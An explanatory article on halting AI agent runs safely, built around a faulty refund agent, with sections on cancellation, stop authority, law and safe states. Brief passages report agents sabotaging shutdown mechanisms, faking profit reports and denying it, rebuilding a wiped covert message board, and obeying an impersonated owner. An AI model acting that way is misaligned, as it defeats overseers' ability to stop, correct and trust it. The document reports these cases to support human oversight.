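# Stopping AI runs safely and recording overridden decisions

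## Runs, stops and overrides: the basic terms

A person who oversees an AI system can intervene in two ways. They can stop the system's work so that it ends in a known, safe and recorded state, or they can change a decision the system has made so that others can later find out what was changed, who changed it and why. Both are called human oversight, and the same screen may offer both, but they need different mechanisms and fail in different ways.

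Halting matters most for AI agents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how regulators interrupt dangerous technology, describes an agentic system as one that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Unlike a chatbot, an agent has direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services, so it can take actions that a chatbot can only describe.

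### How an agent works through a task

A language model on its own produces only text. The program around it, which engineers call a harness, turns that text into action. In the cycle described in Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), the harness calls the model, reads the reply, carries out any actions requested in it, sends back the results and repeats until the task is complete. A tool call is the model's request for one of these actions, such as reading a file or making a payment. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the manual for a kit for building agents, describes the same cycle, which ends when the model gives a response with no tool calls. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, each pass makes exactly one call to the model, which receives the whole conversation history every time.

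The model does not directly affect anything outside the conversation, so a stop has to act on the harness and the tools. Telling the model to stop only adds a line to its next input, and the model may not comply.

A run is one continuous piece of automated work by an AI system, from its start to its end or interruption. Sources define "turn" differently. Joshi uses it for all the work from the initial message until the harness returns control, while Anthropic uses it for a single pass through the loop, so a complex task takes many turns. A button that cancels "after this turn" may therefore allow one more round of tool calls or the whole remaining job, depending on the definition.

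### Effects and commit points

An effect is a change that a run makes outside itself, such as a payment, an e-mail or a deleted file. Much of a run, such as reading a case, working out a sum or drafting a letter, has no effect. In *Stop Means Stop*, a study of six software frameworks for building agents, Khan (2026) defines the moment an effect happens as the commit point, after which the tool can no longer take the action back by itself. For an e-mail, the commit point is the handover for delivery, and for a payment it is the request that captures the money. Computation before the commit point does not count as execution, and neither does asking a control component for permission.

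An in-flight action is one that has started but has not been confirmed as finished when the stop arrives. It may or may not have passed its commit point. For example, the payment service may have made a payment but its confirmation was lost, so the harness cannot determine whether the payment succeeded. The harness can resend the request without paying twice if the request carries an idempotency key, a unique label that the receiver uses to detect repeats and carry out the request only once.

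### The refund example

Suppose an agent works through a batch of 200 customer refunds. Three workers run in parallel, each taking two seconds per refund, so together they handle 1.5 refunds a second. The agent pays the first 87 refunds correctly, but from the 88th on it misreads decimals and pays ten times the amount due.

A supervisor presses stop 20 seconds after the error begins, and the stop takes another 2 seconds to reach the workers. In those 22 seconds the workers start 33 cases, numbers 88 to 120. When the stop arrives, 117 cases are finished, 3 are in flight and 80 have not started. The workers started all three in-flight cases after the supervisor pressed stop.

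### Pause, cancellation, timeout, stop

These words pass for synonyms in everyday use. They differ in what ends the interruption and in what becomes of actions already under way.

A pause holds a run at one point until some condition is met. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it with an optional time limit, after which the run continues. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) likewise expects every intervention to end after a certain time or event, with the automated system taking over again. This is a bad default for an agent that pays ten times too much, because a supervisor who leaves to fetch a colleague may return to find it paying again. A pause can also leave part of the run going. Khan tested five frameworks that ask for approval before an action, and in all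 five the request paused only its own branch of the work while an action in a parallel branch took effect. Khan calls this a sibling leak.

Cancellation is a request to abandon work. *Agentao* (2026), a harness that programmers embed in other software, accepts cancellation of a turn, a single tool call or a background task, and passes the request on to tools that support it. How much a cancellation achieves depends on the framework. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compared five frameworks and two protocols, using their official documentation and released code. The protocols are A2A, through which agents hand tasks to one another, and MCP, which connects models to tools. In the table, an asynchronous tool is one that yields control while it waits, so the program can end it at those points. A synchronous tool keeps control until it finishes.

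| Product | What an operator can cancel | What becomes of work under way |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | The receiver tries to cancel, without guarantee |
| MCP | A request or a task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |
| LangGraph | One run or many | The run's worker stops; a tool call may already have started |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, at once or after the turn | Asynchronous tools end at their next wait; synchronous tools run on |
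| AutoGen | A run, or the whole runtime | Asynchronous tools and code execution end; synchronous tools and the current message finish |
| Semantic Kernel | A group of cooperating agents (experimental), or the runtime | Agents that already have their messages continue |
| CrewAI | Nothing; it has only time and iteration limits | Human review comes after execution |

A run can thus be cancelled while the payment it started still goes through. Joshi saw this gap in a harness Joshi had built. When a 30-second command was interrupted, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted before completion, but in all three trials the command kept running and finished its work. Khan uses the term "cancellation orphan" for an effect that occurs after the caller has seen the cancellation. A timeout is the same request triggered by a clock instead of a person, and its late effects are "timeout zombies".

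A stop, in the strict sense, is an intervention after which the run has no further effect outside the program unless someone authorises a restart. This definition builds on Khan's rule for cancellations and timeouts, under which no effect may occur once the caller has observed the stop. Joshi's core rule, which is easier to meet, requires that no tool starts and no new request goes to the model after the harness accepts a stop. In the refund run, Joshi's rule keeps the 80 waiting cases from starting but does not by itself prevent the 3 already in progress from paying out. Khan's rule forbids any of those 3 from paying out once the supervisor's screen reports the stop.

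A harness can meet the easier rule by itself. The stricter rule requires either a gate, which is a component outside the agent that must allow each effect before it happens, or a screen that keeps showing "stopping" until the last action has settled. The safe state is a separate choice, made in advance. It is the condition in which a stopped run does the least harm to those who depend on it.

### Shutting down a service and rolling back a run

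Shutting down a whole service takes it away from people whose work had nothing wrong with it, and does not establish what condition each interrupted job is in. On June 12, 2026, the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone; access returned in stages, the last on July 1.

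A stop can also fall short in the opposite way, because it applies only to one run and not to runs started later. During tests at OpenAI in 2026, agents meant to work in isolation set up a shared message board. Zhan and colleagues report that after the experiments were halted and the repository holding the board was wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days.

Rollback returns a run to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of chosen parts of its state from which someone can examine or continue the run. According to Zhan and colleagues, rollback in LangGraph restores the program's own state. Restoring the refund agent's memory to the moment before case 88, for example, does not move any money back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* uses the term more broadly, to include compensation for every effect committed since the checkpoint.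 Compensation is a new action that offsets a committed effect, such as recovering an overpayment. It does not erase the effect, and some effects, such as a sent e-mail, have no inverse. In *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents withdraw the right actions, withdrawing an action likewise halts any part still pending but leaves completed effects in place.

### Acting on execution and acting on a decision

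An override occurs when a person replaces a decision the system made. A stop halts execution without changing any decisions. When the refund run stops, 80 customers have not yet received money, but nobody has decided to deny them refunds, and the agent's decisions on the finished cases still stand. If the supervisor instead overrides the decision on a single refund, the workers continue with the next one.

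Stops and overrides both fit the account of outside supervision in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026). In this account, the system can produce a decision without the supervisor, but the supervisor can prevent, modify or override the result, or intervene in the process itself.

A system can let people stop it without letting them override its decisions, or the reverse. A program that scores a loan application in a fraction of a second finishes before anyone can stop it, but a clerk can still replace the score before the letter goes out. Robots often have a stop but no override. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes five modes of human authority over robots. In the interrupt mode, a person may pause or stop the robot at any time. Another mode lets the person take direct control, and another allows only inspection afterwards. An operator with only the interrupt mode can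 halt the robot but cannot steer it. Policies can also cover one ability better than the other. On the five-step scale of *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a policy that defines override or deactivation for some critical scenarios, but not comprehensively for both, reaches only the middle step. The European Union's AI Act lists the two abilities in separate points.

The harness must also distinguish a refusal from a stop in what it tells the model. *Sema Code* (2026), an engine for coding agents, keeps a user's refusal permanently in the conversation history and handles an ordinary abort signal separately. That seems right, because a refusal, unlike an abort, expresses a judgement, and that judgement should still hold an hour later. Joshi lists confusing the two as a known fault, in which a stop closes an open approval request and the harness then tells the model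 that the person denied the action. *Agentao* may be vulnerable to this fault, since it turns both denied and cancelled calls into messages that instruct the model not to attempt the denied action by other means.

### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal is a later decision that cancels or replaces an earlier one made by a system or a person. Overrides are the most familiar kind. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work that people and agents share, has a dedicated event for overrides, in which a person approves a changed version of the agent's output and the record shows what changed and why. A yes-or-no field marks whether the person kept the agent's decision and only improved how it was expressed. For example, a supervisor keeps the decision when rewording the letter that accompanies a refund, but replaces it when lowering the sum.

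People also reverse human decisions, including their own. A supervisor might approve a batch and withdraw the approval a minute later, or her manager might withdraw it for her. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests what happens when the withdrawal comes immediately before the agent's first change. Neither of the two agent frameworks it examined, LangChain's approval component and the OpenHands kit, rereads the approval policy when the tool runs, so a withdrawal can be recorded without affecting the action. *Mandato* (2026), a scheme of signed authorisations for agents, makes revocation a separate signed act that is sent to every point of enforcement and logged. It also provides for ratification, where the person responsible approves after the fact an action that the system had denied or referred upwards.

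In the remaining kind of override, an automatic rule blocks what a person has decided. Under *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, a human approval changes the facts on which the system evaluates the action a second time, and the system can still deny it. Joshi similarly wants prohibitions decided before any request for approval, with no later layer able to turn a refusal into permission, though Joshi's own harness does not yet decide all prohibitions first. If a supervisor approves a refund and a spending cap blocks it, the company may have intended that, because a cap is there to catch mistaken approvals.

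Each kind of overridden decision needs its own record, because someone or something different decides the outcome each time. An override entry must show the system's original decision and the name of the person who replaced it. An entry for a withdrawn approval must show both human decisions and their times, because whatever the run did between them was permitted. When a rule blocks an approval, the entry must identify the rule, because naming only the supervisor would attribute to her an outcome she decided against. A single field marked "overridden" would not distinguish these cases. These entries belong in the audit log, a record of events that lets others establish later what happened and who decided it. *Mandato* requires corrections to the log to be made by adding new entries, never by editing old ones.

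## Who may stop a run, and on what grounds

The supervisor in the refund example pressed stop on her own judgement, 20 seconds after the agent began to overpay. She could do so only because her company had decided beforehand that she had permission to halt the batch, that a handful of odd payments was reason enough, and that she did not need a colleague's consent. Perez sorts such decisions into four dimensions. Technical affordances are the interruptions the technology makes possible, including how fast they work and what damage they do. Interruption authority is the power to order a halt, if necessary over someone's objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a halt. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people start or dispute a stop.

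Only the affordances, the technical means of stopping a run, are mainly an engineering matter. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, it had the technical means to cut access. According to Perez, the company and the government disputed who should hold the power to stop, what evidence justified using it, and who had the last word on the models' safety. A company that runs agents faces the same questions on a smaller scale, and it should answer them before the first run, because nobody will have time to negotiate while an agent is moving money out of an account.

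### Open, restricted and automatic stops

Anyone may press the emergency button beside an escalator, because people need no training to see the hazard and stopping is usually safe. Even so, people fail to press it. Perez recounts how a man fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence that the campaign worked, but telling people where the button is and that they may press it takes almost no effort.

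People also misuse stops that anyone can trigger. The British rail operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay. Washington's transit authority didn't publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

Chemical plants let only trained staff stop a process, because an abrupt halt can release the heat, pressure or gas that the running process contains. But the person who sees the danger may then have no authority to act on it. California addressed this problem after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. According to Perez, any refinery employee there may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Trained people can also hesitate to stop. Pilots must abandon an unstable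 landing approach and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

Passenger alarms on British trains apply the brakes at a platform, but between stations they only send a message to the driver, who may carry on to the next platform. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. A stop button that only sends a request must show at once that the request has arrived.

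The number of people who may stop a run should depend on how much harm a needless stop would do. Halting the refund batch makes some customers wait for their money, so every clerk who can see the payments might as well be able to stop it. Halting an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database is more like shutting down the chemical plant, so the California arrangement seems better there.

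With software, though, "anyone" may include strangers on the internet. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants a mechanism outside the agent to authenticate stop commands and verify the sender's authority. Perez also wants equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, to have a marked manual control that works without credentials. These demands are compatible because someone standing beside the oven is much less likely to be an impostor than someone sending it a message. The display-name case also suggests limiting the stop command to halting the run, since most of the damage came from deleting files and transferring privileges.

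Automatic triggers do not depend on anyone noticing a problem or daring to act. Suppose the refunds are all about the same size and the company caps the batch at its expected total, the value of 200 normal refunds. The first 87 payments are correct and use 87 of the 200, and each faulty payment uses another 10. Eleven faulty payments bring the total to 197, so a gate enforcing the cap would refuse the twelfth, about eight seconds after the error began. The supervisor's stop arrived after 30 faulty payments had gone out. A limit on single payments would catch the first faulty one, as long as ordinary refunds vary much less than tenfold.

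But a limit stops a run only when the quantity it measures gets too high. If the agent had misread the decimals the other way and paid a tenth of each sum, it would not have reached any spending cap. An error limit, which halts a run after a set number of failures, would have missed both mistakes because the payment service accepted every payment and reported no failures.

An alarm that only informs people is weaker than an automatic halt. A gas release killed four workers at DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014 after control room staff attributed several high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem. Halting a run whenever its monitoring stops sending signals could be a useful default for agents. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules applied the same principle to drivers. A driver who ran over a warning detonator and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal.

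### Objections

Objections should come after a stop, because a stop that has to wait for every objection is useless in an emergency. Anthropic withdrew its models first and contested the directive while they were offline. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the United States Congress, follows the same order. As Perez describes it, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the shutdown order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to decide within five days, and the company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

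The right to object still matters, because a stop can do harm beyond the interruption itself. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the United States government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, partly because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with a second one to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Someone who halts all of a company's agents because one of them misread decimals should expect the same objection the court raised, and needs some reason to think that the others share the fault.

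The agent should have no say in whether its run is stopped. Perez argues that it should be unable to decide whether it must obey a valid command, or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command. It may still report facts that affect how to stop, such as that a transfer is half complete.

### The evidence for a stop, and who holds it

A person may have good grounds to stop a run before anyone knows what went wrong. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 within days of its second crash, before investigators had found a cause. China acted on 11 March, the European regulator on the 12th and the American one on the 13th. Returning the aircraft to service required far stronger evidence, and the fleet flew again only after specified repairs. It makes sense to require less evidence for stopping an AI run than for restarting it too, because most halts are easier to reverse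 than the payments they prevent.

An assistant may drift away from its task through steps that each look reasonable, and a trigger that checks each step separately will miss the drift. Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SafetyDrift* (2026), which Perez cites, tested a monitor that checks the sequence of steps instead. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. This result is encouraging, but Perez does not give a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many sound runs the monitor would have halted.

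The agent's own account is poor evidence. In another experiment that Perez cites, financial agents threatened with dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and later denied it. The experimenters deliberately pressured the agents, so the result shows only that such behaviour is possible, but that is enough reason to check the refunds against the bank's records rather than the agent's summary of what it paid.

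The first people to learn of a fault may have no authority to act on it. In the refund run, they are the customers, who can see the overpayment on their statements. A company that sends their messages to an ordinary complaints queue has in effect decided that what they know is not grounds for stopping the run.

The same problem arises between companies. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, see how it behaves in practice but often cannot inspect the underlying model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to examine hiring systems built on another company's model. They argue that deployers can struggle to oversee such a system when there are gaps in what the model's supplier discloses. Perez makes a related comparison with aviation. Airlines do not build their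 aircraft, but they have their own engineers and flight data, as well as the support of independent investigators, whereas users of AI models mostly rely on what the supplier tells them.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose that stopping the refund batch costs 2,000 euros in delay and rechecking, whether or not anything is wrong. Suppose also that, if there is a fault, a stop now would prevent 50,000 euros of harm. Write *C* for the cost of the stop, *H* for the harm it would prevent and *p* for the probability of a fault. Continuing has an expected loss of *p* × *H* and stopping costs *C*, so the supervisor should stop when

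*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*.

The threshold here is 2,000 / 50,000, or 4%, so a supervisor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is overpaying should stop it. Most people would probably wait until they were fairly sure, which is far too late by this calculation.

*H* covers only harm that the stop can still prevent, so it shrinks as the run proceeds. If the 50,000 euros is spread evenly over the 80 waiting refunds, each accounts for 625 euros. With 40 refunds left, the threshold doubles to 8%, and with 8 left it reaches 40%. With 3 left, a stop costs more than it could save, even if the fault is certain.

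The rule also leaves out the option of checking first. Suppose the supervisor could find out for certain whether the fault is real by spending ten seconds with the payment records. In that time the workers start another 15 refunds, which adds 9,375 euros of harm if it is. She would then also stop the run, which costs 2,000 euros, so checking first has an expected loss of *p* × 11,375 euros. That is less than the 2,000 euros for stopping at once whenever *p* is below about 17.6%. When *p* is between 4% and 17.6%, the supervisor would stop at once under the simple rule, although checking first has a lower expected loss. Real checks are seldom so conclusive, and a less reliable one narrows this range. If holding the run while she checks costs little, and the hold does not lapse by itself, that may be better than either stopping at once or checking while the run continues.

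The calculation also omits two things that are harder to quantify. First, the supervisor has to guess *p*, and guesses of 2% and 10% lead to opposite decisions. Second, *C* and *H* may fall on different people. The operator bears the loss from a needless stop, while customers or strangers may bear the harm from a missed one, so an operator that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for stopping too high. Perez likewise notes that whoever profits from continued operation may have no incentive to interrupt it. For harm that no payment can repair, such as a death, a fixed limit is safer than a calculation whose result depends on the value someone assigned to that harm.

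### Answering for missed and needless stops

At a threshold of 4%, a supervisor who follows the rule exactly will find nothing wrong 24 times out of 25. If her manager treats each of those stops as a mistake, she will soon wait until she is nearly certain of a problem. It is fairer and safer to judge a stop by what she knew at the time. London's railway byelaws similarly punish people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which leaves an honest mistake unpunished.

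When nobody stops a run that should have been stopped, several people may have had a chance to act. Perez points out that when everyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible afterwards to trace responsibility to anyone. Tracing it is easier with software than with escalators, because an audit log can record who saw a warning and who pressed the stop button.

A company may also put a person beside the stop button mainly to have someone to blame. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, three legal scholars whose work Perez discusses, borrow the term "liability sponge" for a human who takes responsibility without having real control. Before holding a supervisor accountable for a missed stop, an investigator should establish that she had the evidence, the permission and a working control in time to act. If the company had divided these among people who could not reach one another, whoever designed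 the arrangement is responsible for the failure.

### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez also looked at what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents under fixed rules, and Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure set in advance. Perez removed 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

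Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, about 80%. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, companies and other private institutions made 76, government bodies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34 by cutting the system off. Only the remaining 32 were technical stops that acted inside the system in real time, which is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch".

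Perez then asked whether a stop had been possible in the 972 cases without one. In 340, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable but not available. For 506 of those, a stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to carry it out or compel it. For the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

These figures are less precise than they look. In 80% of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but since most incidents have the same answer, much of that agreement could arise by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46. They agreed less often on whether a stop had been feasible (60% of cases, a score of 0.32). The division into legal and technical gaps has no agreement figure. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which both models agreed and changed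 the coding in 5.

Much of the figure of 506 depends on one coding rule, which classed harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. Among 35 incidents in which an agentic system lacked a stop, however, the missing element was technical in 30. Those 30 include 15 vehicles and 8 robots but only 6 software agents, so they are weak evidence about refund batches, and Perez treats the breakdown as exploratory. It is still more relevant to someone building an agent than the headline result, which mostly concerns whether outsiders could force a company to act.

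The database is biased because it holds only publicly reported incidents. If a clerk notices an overpayment and halts the run after two refunds, no newspaper will write about it. The 80% therefore describes known incidents of harm and near harm, not the rate at which stops fail. The 340 unused stops are more useful to an operator, because they suggest that people who are given a stop won't necessarily use it. The exact number is uncertain, since the coders often disagreed about whether a stop had been available.

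### What the law requires

Few laws deal with stopping an AI system while it runs. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including statutes, standards and company policies. The table lists the provisions most relevant to someone building a stop or an override.

| Provision | Who acts | Grounds | Legal force in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | The person overseeing a high-risk system may disregard, override or reverse its output | Any particular situation | Law, but not yet applicable |
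| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The same person may intervene or stop the system | None specified | Law, but not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer must suspend use | Reason to consider that use under the instructions may present a risk | Law, but not yet applicable |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, MANAGE 2.4 | Organisations assign responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system | Performance or outcomes inconsistent with the intended use | Voluntary |
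| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | The head of a central government agency may request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a lesser measure | A defined incident | Bill only |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty. *Article 14* (European Commission, text as consolidated on 27 July 2026) covers high-risk systems, a legal class that includes systems for recruitment and border control. The provider must supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it override its output and bring it "to a halt in a safe state". Both abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate" to the system's risk, autonomy and context. A refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class, and if so, Article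 14 would not require it to have a stop button.

The duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The rules will still leave large gaps. Article 14 requires the provider to build in a way to stop the system, but Perez finds no rule on who may order a halt, on what evidence, or who is responsible if the halt comes too late. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The deployer decides for itself whether it has reason for concern, often knowing little about the model. No public authority may stop the system itself, and nobody has to confirm that it has stopped.

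Korea's provision is stronger in one respect, because a public official, rather than the company, judges whether the danger is grave enough. The recipient of a request must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so the law may require a company to use a mechanism it never had to install. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because any central agency may use it and no dedicated body is ready to do so.

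In the United States, MANAGE 2.4 is part of a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would legally require developers above a certain size to be able to stop their models producing output, cut off access, suspend an identified pattern of use and shut the system down. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor. The House referred it to a subcommittee, and it had not become law by early October.

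By Perez's count, which includes powers of public authorities as well as duties on companies, seven of the forty instruments contain binding stop provisions. The forty include thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would reduce the total to 28. Only three of the seven apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, the Korean act in the table and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Among the other four, California's requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Only the EU AI Act specifies the condition in which a halted system should end up, a "safe state", and it does not define the term.

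## Choosing the state a stopped run should end in

The AI Act does not define "safe state", so whoever builds or runs a system has to decide what it means for that system. Safety depends on what happens to the people around the system, so switching it off may not be safe. When the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the order took effect immediately, but Perez notes that aircraft already in the air could complete their "soonest planned landing".

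A stopped system may still depend on something that is running. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. As Perez recounts, firefighters shut off its fuel and, following the railway's instructions, switched off the electrical breakers. Shutting down a burning locomotive made sense, but without it the air brakes lost pressure, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and 47 people died. The Canadian regulator responded with rules on securing stopped trains.

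The refund batch could fail in a similar way. Suppose each worker reserves its case so that no other worker pays the same refund, and the reservation lapses unless the worker keeps renewing it. If someone kills a worker just after it sends a payment, the reservation lapses and another worker may pay the customer again.

### The Cruise collision

A safe state can also be wrong because the system has assessed its situation incorrectly. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to the *Consent Order*, Cruise's 2024 settlement with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the taxi braked but still hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

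The second movement was a "pullover maneuver", according to the law firm's investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Pulling over normally gets a damaged car out of traffic, but the taxi had misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision (Fortune, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the taxi had also failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged its own position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent concluded these errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

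The taxi could pull over to the kerb or stay where it was. Pulling over is better after a minor bump, but if someone is under the car, any movement can injure them. The taxi chose based on its own reading of the crash, which was wrong. It would have been safer to stay put until a person, or a sensor that didn't share the error, confirmed that nobody was underneath. Staying put would sometimes block a lane needlessly, and it would be dangerous on a level crossing, so it can't be the default everywhere. In general, though, the default should be whichever state does least harm if the system is mistaken about what has happened.

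Cruise's first two written reports to the regulator left out everything after the first stop, although the company had supplied video of the whole incident. It first described the dragging in a report on 3 November and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. An operator could accidentally make the same omission by logging a run as stopped when the workers have halted but payments are still going through.

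### Stop categories and emergency stops

Machine builders choose among three ways of stopping, which the international standard IEC 60204-1 numbers from 0 to 2. As Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, explains them, they differ in what happens to the power:

- **Category 0:** the machine loses power at once, so its stop is uncontrolled.
- **Category 1:** the machine keeps power until it has come to a controlled stop, and then loses it.
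- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

The builder's risk assessment determines which stop categories a machine needs. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the manufacturer wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode.

An emergency stop must also follow the principles in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850. It must respond to a single human action, work at all times and take priority over every other function. The machine must then stay stopped until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart it. Stopping must not create new hazards or impair other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Some equipment, such as the magnetic chuck that grips a workpiece, may therefore have to keep running. An emergency stop supplements guards and other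 safeguards but cannot replace them.

ISO also requires that the person pressing the button not have to consider the consequences, so the designer has to consider them beforehand. In the previous section, the supervisor did have to consider them, weighing the cost of a stop against the harm it would prevent. A well-chosen safe state reduces that need by making stops cheaper. If an arrangement for paying the waiting customers by hand cuts the cost from 2,000 euros to 500, the threshold for stopping falls from 4% to 1%. The supervisor could then stop on almost any reasonable suspicion, without a calculation.

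### Applying the categories to software

The nearest software equivalent of category 0 is to kill the program, cut its network connections and cancel the keys and passwords that give it access to other systems. TechTarget, a technology publication, calls this a hard stop. It is fast, but it can interrupt the program between sending a payment and recording it, and then the company no longer knows whom it has paid.

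For category 1, each worker finishes or withdraws its current step before the harness removes its access. This needs a time limit, because a worker that hangs would otherwise keep its access indefinitely. When the limit expires, the harness can fall back on a hard stop.

For category 2, the harness holds the run with its memory and access intact. TechTarget describes one such hold, a "session quarantine", which suspends a problematic task or queue without crashing the agent. Wenglor's restriction for machines seems right for agents too, since a hold can lapse.

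The analogy with a factory is weakest when the power is cut, because a hard stop achieves less in software. A motor soon stops pushing when it loses power, but a payment order that has already left the program can still go through. Perez points out that even cutting the electricity leaves such effects in place and may corrupt the logs that investigators need.

The harness can also save a program's memory while cancelling its access to the payment service, because the two are separate. Many machines lack this option. A robot arm, for example, may need power to hold up a load, in which case it cannot keep its position without also keeping the ability to move. For a suspected fault, saving the memory and cancelling the access is usually better than copying any of the three categories directly.

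The controlled part of a category 1 stop is riskier with an agent than with a machine. A machine can brake properly even if it was cutting the wrong part, but an agent that has been misreading decimals will still misread them as it finishes its current refund. An agent may also use the extra time to avoid being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with thirteen models and over 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those tests were artificial, and a benchmark of more realistic scenarios found misaligned behaviour of this kind at a rate of about 16%. Even so, ordinary program code outside the agent should decide which steps to finish and which to withdraw.

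### Stopping in the right order

A chemical plant has to shut down in a fixed order. Perez describes several layers of protection, from the operator's response to an alarm, through automatic shutdown, to relief valves and physical containment. The automatic layer closes valves when a measurement crosses a threshold, bringing the plant to a state engineers defined in advance. In a common design, a loss of power or signal has the same effect.

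Such a default exposed an attack in 2017, reportedly on a Saudi petrochemical plant. The malware, later named Triton, was built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, but the controllers went into a safe state and shut the process down. The shutdown led investigators to the malware.

Agents can have similar defaults. TechTarget suggests that an agent should switch to a locked or limited mode if the kill switch loses its network connection. OpenAI has a default for when people have not yet reached a decision. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule would not help with the refund batch, which takes little more than two minutes.

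The order also matters in software, though for different reasons. Suppose a dispatcher program hands out the refund cases. If the harness stops the workers first, the dispatcher may treat their cases as abandoned and start new workers on them, so the harness has to stop the dispatcher first. It should then block new payments but keep its ability to look up old ones, because without that access it can't find out whether the three in-flight payments went through. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act lists four measures, but Perez notes that it does not specify their order.

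### Effects on other runs

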